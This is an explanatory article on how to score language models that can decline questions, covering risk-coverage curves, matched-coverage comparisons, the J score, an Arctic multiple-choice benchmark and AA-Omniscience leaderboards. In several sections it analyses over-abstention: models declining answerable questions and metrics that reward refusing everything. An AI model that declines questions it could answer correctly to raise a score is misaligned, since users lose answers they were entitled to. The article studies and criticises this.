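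They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions with targets between 0 and 0.9, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with Explicit Risk Thresholding or a fixed penalty hardly changed their behavior. When told to answer everything, the model trained with RLEC was almost as accurate as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning (57.4% compared with 58.2%).

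The researchers compared RLEC with RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence. A separate rule then removes answers whose stated confidence is below the target accuracy, ρ*. For each question, the researchers gave 1 − ρ* points for a right answer, −ρ* for a wrong one and 0 for declining, and they averaged the scores over ten targets. The shortfall is the average number of percentage points by which accuracy on attempted questions fell below the target.

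| Model size | Method | Score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | RLCR | 0.235 | 9.0 |
| 4B | RLEC | 0.214 | 1.3 |
| 30B | RLCR | 0.236 | 2.5 |
| 30B | RLEC | 0.261 | 0.1 |

The smaller RLEC model kept closer to its targets than RLCR but scored lower, while the larger one did better than RLCR on both measures. These figures pool all the questions, so they mostly reflect the larger benchmarks. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, even the larger RLEC model missed its targets by an average of 36.8 points. It answered only 8.3% of those questions correctly when it had to answer them all, so for most targets it should have declined nearly every question.

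## Can one number describe both accuracy and coverage?

We can rank some answers without deciding how harmful an error is, using what decision theorists call dominance. If one answer has at least as many true claims as another and no more false ones, it is at least as good however heavily we penalize errors.

Among the five biographies of the chemist, dominance settles five of the ten possible pairs. A, B, C and D all beat E, which has no true claims and the most false ones. A also beats D, because it makes one true claim and no false ones. In the other five pairs, the answer with more true claims also has more false ones:

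| Pair | Extra true claims | Extra false claims | The longer answer is better if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| B instead of D | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| B instead of A | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| C instead of D | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| C instead of A | 31 | 8 | 3.9 |
| C instead of B | 23 | 7 | 3.3 |

A single score that ranks these pairs has to set how many true claims offset a false one. Average accuracy ranks A above B, but the per-claim score does so only if λ is above 8. F1@20 ranks C above B, as the per-claim score does when λ is below 3.3.

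A score should at least never rank an answer above one that dominates it. Average accuracy meets this requirement, but it gives A the same score as an answer with 40 true claims and no false ones. F1@K likewise gives D and E the same score.

Dominance also assumes that adding a true claim never makes an answer worse. A reader might disagree if the answer included 40 true but obvious claims about chemistry.

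### The risk–coverage curve

An evaluator can show the whole trade-off between accuracy and coverage instead of choosing how to weigh one against the other. For short questions, evaluators usually do this with a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the questions a model answers (risk) against the share of questions it answers (coverage).

To draw the curve, the evaluator has the model answer every question and give a confidence for each answer. The evaluator then sorts the answers from most to least confident and, at each answer in the list, calculates the risk if the model gave only the answers up to that point. The table below compares two invented models, X and Y, on six questions. Both report the same six confidences to keep the table short.

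| Answers given | Lowest confidence | Coverage | X's latest answer | X's risk | Y's latest answer | Y's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 17% | right | 0 | right | 0 |
| 2 | 90% | 33% | right | 0 | wrong | 0.50 |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | wrong | 0.33 | right | 0.33 |
| 4 | 70% | 67% | right | 0.25 | right | 0.25 |
| 5 | 40% | 83% | wrong | 0.40 | right | 0.20 |
| 6 | 20% | 100% | wrong | 0.50 | right | 0.17 |

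Only the order of the confidences matters. If X halved all of its confidences, its curve would stay the same.

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, where lower is better. With six questions, the area is the average of the six risks, which is 0.25 for X and 0.24 for Y. Despite these similar scores, the models suit different uses. If a company shows customers only the third of answers the model is most confident in, X makes no errors, while half of Y's answers are wrong. If it shows every answer, X makes three errors and Y makes one.

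The area also depends on both how much a model knows and how well it recognizes its own mistakes. If a model's confidences were random, its risk at every coverage would on average equal its overall error rate, and so would the area. X's area is half its overall error rate of 0.50, so its confidences are useful. Y's area is low only because Y gets most questions right. It is still higher than Y's overall error rate of 0.17, so Y's confidences are worse than random.

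### Models that give only one point

A model that only answers or declines has no confidence threshold to adjust. It therefore has one coverage and one risk, and appears as a single point on the plot.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but the second answers 72% of all questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the first. Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

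They solve this by comparing models at matched coverage. If a model trained to decline some questions answers 73% of the total, the evaluator sets another model's confidence threshold so that it also answers 73%, then compares the error rates.

At the same coverage, training can lower the error rate only by correcting wrong answers or withholding them. Suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 30 questions, including 24 that it used to get wrong, and on the rest it fixes five more mistakes than it introduces. That leaves 40 − 24 − 5 = 11 wrong answers out of 70, an error rate of 16%. If a confidence threshold on the original model withheld 30 answers, including the same 24 errors, it would leave 16 wrong answers out of 70, an error rate of 23%.

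Zhang and colleagues used this breakdown to study TruthRL, a training method with an error penalty of 1. On average over three models and three question sets, the original model was wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. Applying a confidence threshold to the original model did much worse with a simple confidence estimate (59.5%) but slightly better with one that samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning (84.6%). TruthRL still had a lower error rate than the better threshold, because it had learned to answer more questions correctly.

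The researchers then trained models only for accuracy and added a confidence threshold afterwards. When they estimated confidence from the model's internal state and set the threshold to match TruthRL's coverage, this method's average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. A developer can also adjust coverage after training by moving the threshold, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for declining.

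### Does a model decline the right questions?

Matched coverage requires a second system to compare with. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, test a model on its own in two stages. The model first answers a question or says "I don't know". If it declines, the evaluator makes it give its best guess anyway and grades the guess. This yields two measures:

- Error capture is the share of all the wrong answers, including wrong guesses, that the model at first withheld.
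- Correct-answer retention is the share of all the right answers that the model gave in the first stage.

Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives a combined score, J. These are the results for the earlier invented test of 100 questions, on which the model would get 54 right if it answered everything:

| Questions the model answers | Error capture | Correct-answer retention | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
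| The 60 it is at least 60% sure of | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| The 40 it is 95% sure of | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

A model gets 0 for answering everything or declining everything, and it would get about 0 for declining at random.

Zong and colleagues used the protocol on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. The table below covers three of the five methods they compared. One is an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and another is a threshold on the model's stated confidence. The third, I-CALM, is a prompt that includes a request for the model's confidence, the points for each outcome, and principles such as not making assumptions without evidence.

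| Model | Method | Coverage | Error rate among answers | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" instruction | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.006 |
| Llama 3 8B | Confidence threshold | 44.7% | 57.1% | 0.275 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 0.490 |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" instruction | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.345 |
| GPT-5 mini | Confidence threshold | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.482 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.444 |

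The simple instruction gave Llama by far its lowest error rate, but only because the model declined 998 of every 1,000 questions, which J reveals. The evidence for I-CALM is more mixed. The researchers report an average improvement in J of 28.7% over the best method at the same coverage, but most of that gain comes from Llama, and the plain threshold worked slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini.

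In a further test, GPT-5 mini's behavior hardly changed when the announced penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 point to 100. It changed much more when the reward for declining rose from 0.4 points to 40, and error capture increased from 48% to 78%. Yet with 40 points for declining and 1 for a right answer, the model would have scored highest by declining every question, and it still answered 68% of the questions it could get right.

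J also implies a penalty for wrong answers, which grows with the share of questions a model can get right. Suppose a model would get R questions right and W wrong if it answered all of them. J is the number of right answers it gives divided by R, minus the number of wrong answers it gives divided by W. This ranks the model's possible strategies in the same order as a score with an error penalty of R/W. That penalty is 54/46, or about 1.2, in the invented test, and 9 for a model that could get 90 out of 100 questions right.

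### High accuracy from declining

Some tests give full credit for declining a question that has no right answer. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. One version includes the right answer, and the other replaces it with a wrong one. Both offer the option "I abstain from answering". Accuracy here is the share of all responses that pick the right answer when it is there or abstain when it isn't.

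The table shows three of the eight tested models and an imaginary program that always abstains. The shares of right and wrong answers are estimates from the published accuracy and abstention rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Right, answer present | Wrong, answer present | Abstained, answer present | Abstained, answer absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 0.541 | 34% | 3% | 63.0% | 74.1% |
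| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.458 | 45% | 19% | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.298 | 58% | 42% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Always abstains | 0.500 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Astra had the highest accuracy of the eight models, although it abstained on 63% of the questions for which the right answer was available. Sol picked the right answer far more often but ranked second to last. A program that always abstains would beat every model except Astra.

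Wilcox and colleagues also report how much more often a model abstains when the right answer is removed, a measure that gives the imaginary program no advantage. The average increase was only about five percentage points. The largest were 11.1 points for Astra and 10.8 for Fable 5.1, and only these two increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Counting all of Astra's refusals as failures would be unfair, because a model that doesn't know the answer may be right to abstain even if the answer is among the options. A forced guess after each refusal would show how often Astra didn't know the answer, but the benchmark doesn't include one. The questions also call for some caution, because language models wrote and checked them and no Arctic expert reviewed them.

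### Scores on public leaderboards

SimpleQA has its own combined score, the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. If a model gets c questions right and i wrong out of N, this simplifies to

combined score = 2c/(N + c + i)

This is F1@K with N in place of K, so it always favors answering when the model is more likely to be right than wrong, even where an error would have serious consequences.

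The paper that introduced SimpleQA also suggested a score with a chosen error penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, adopted this with a penalty of 1. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, and their benchmark has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, which models must answer without a search engine. The prompt tells the model that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. The two main measures, apart from overall accuracy, are

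index = 100 × (right − wrong)/all questions

hallucination rate = wrong/(all questions − right)

Partly correct answers score 0 on the index. A model that declines every question also scores 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in the original results. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

The leaders have changed quickly. The September figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, and the December figures come from its successor, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy and calls the index a net score.

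| Measure | Leader, September 2026 | Leader, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Index or net score | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 |
| Overall accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% |
| Hallucination rate | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% |

In September, each measure had a different leader. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, but its 43 points on the index put it just behind GPT-6 Astra. It gave more right answers than Astra and also more wrong ones, so neither model was better on both counts. A slightly smaller penalty for wrong answers would have put Fable 5.1 first. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, which it could only have achieved by declining or partly answering nearly every question it couldn't get right.

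The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it divides wrong answers by the questions a model did not get right, rather than by the questions it attempted. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. It failed to get 21% right, so its hallucination rate is 12 divided by 21, or about 57%. By the same calculation, Claude 4.1 Opus, which led the original index in 2025, had a lower rate of about 49%, although it answered about 31% of an easier set of questions incorrectly.

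One model can therefore dominate another and still have a higher hallucination rate. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of declining it, and made no new errors, its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. The rate is still useful for describing what a model does when it lacks the answer.

### What the laboratories publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a net score, right answers minus wrong ones, on the public part of AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. Anthropic also publishes the shares of right, wrong and declined questions, which show that Mythos 5.1 declined less often and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Those increases nearly cancel out in the net score, so the score alone doesn't show that the model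 answered more often.

Net scores from different testers may not be comparable, even on the same benchmark. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 the equivalent of 0.43, which differs from the other tester's score for Mythos 5.1. Artificial Analysis used the full set of questions and tested Fable 5.1 with safeguards that can pass a question to an older model. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

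OpenAI has published error rates both per claim and per answer, and the two can rank models differently. In the chart from the GPT-5 release, o3 has a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher share of answers with at least one major error (22.0% against 20.6%). One possible reason is that o3 made more claims per answer.

The same chart applies to the earlier comparison between GPT-4o and the faster version of GPT-5. GPT-4o made 0.9 more correct claims per answer and, by a rough calculation, 0.4 more incorrect ones. GPT-5's answers are therefore better only if λ is above about 2.4.

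OpenAI also puts an explicit price on length in HealthBench, a test in which graders check answers to health questions against lists of criteria. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. This changes the ranking:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
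|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

Astra moves from third place to first, although the answers and grades are the same. The adjustment is public, so readers can check how much of the ranking depends on it. But it penalizes characters rather than errors, so it treats a necessary warning the same as a repeated sentence.

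### One number or several?

A single number is sometimes unavoidable. A leaderboard has to put one model first, a company usually has to choose one model for a task, and training requires a single reward. If several measures are published, someone still has to choose between them, and each developer can advertise the one on which its own model does best. Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index, which its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* page calls "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric".

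The argument for reporting several numbers is that users disagree about the penalty. Readers can use a model's counts of right and wrong answers to calculate its score for any λ, but they can't recover those counts from a single score. A model that declines every question and one that gets half right and half wrong would both have an AA-Omniscience index of 0. When Claude Fable 5 set a record on the benchmark in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) added that the score came from high accuracy and not from few hallucinations, which readers couldn't have known from the index.

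Combining measures can also reward a model for refusing questions it could answer correctly. According to the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5%. If that rate is 1 minus the hallucination rate, Fable 5.2's figures contribute about 10.04 points to the index. Replacing one refusal in every hundred questions with a right answer would lower the contribution to 10.00. The same change would raise the benchmark's own net score by one point.
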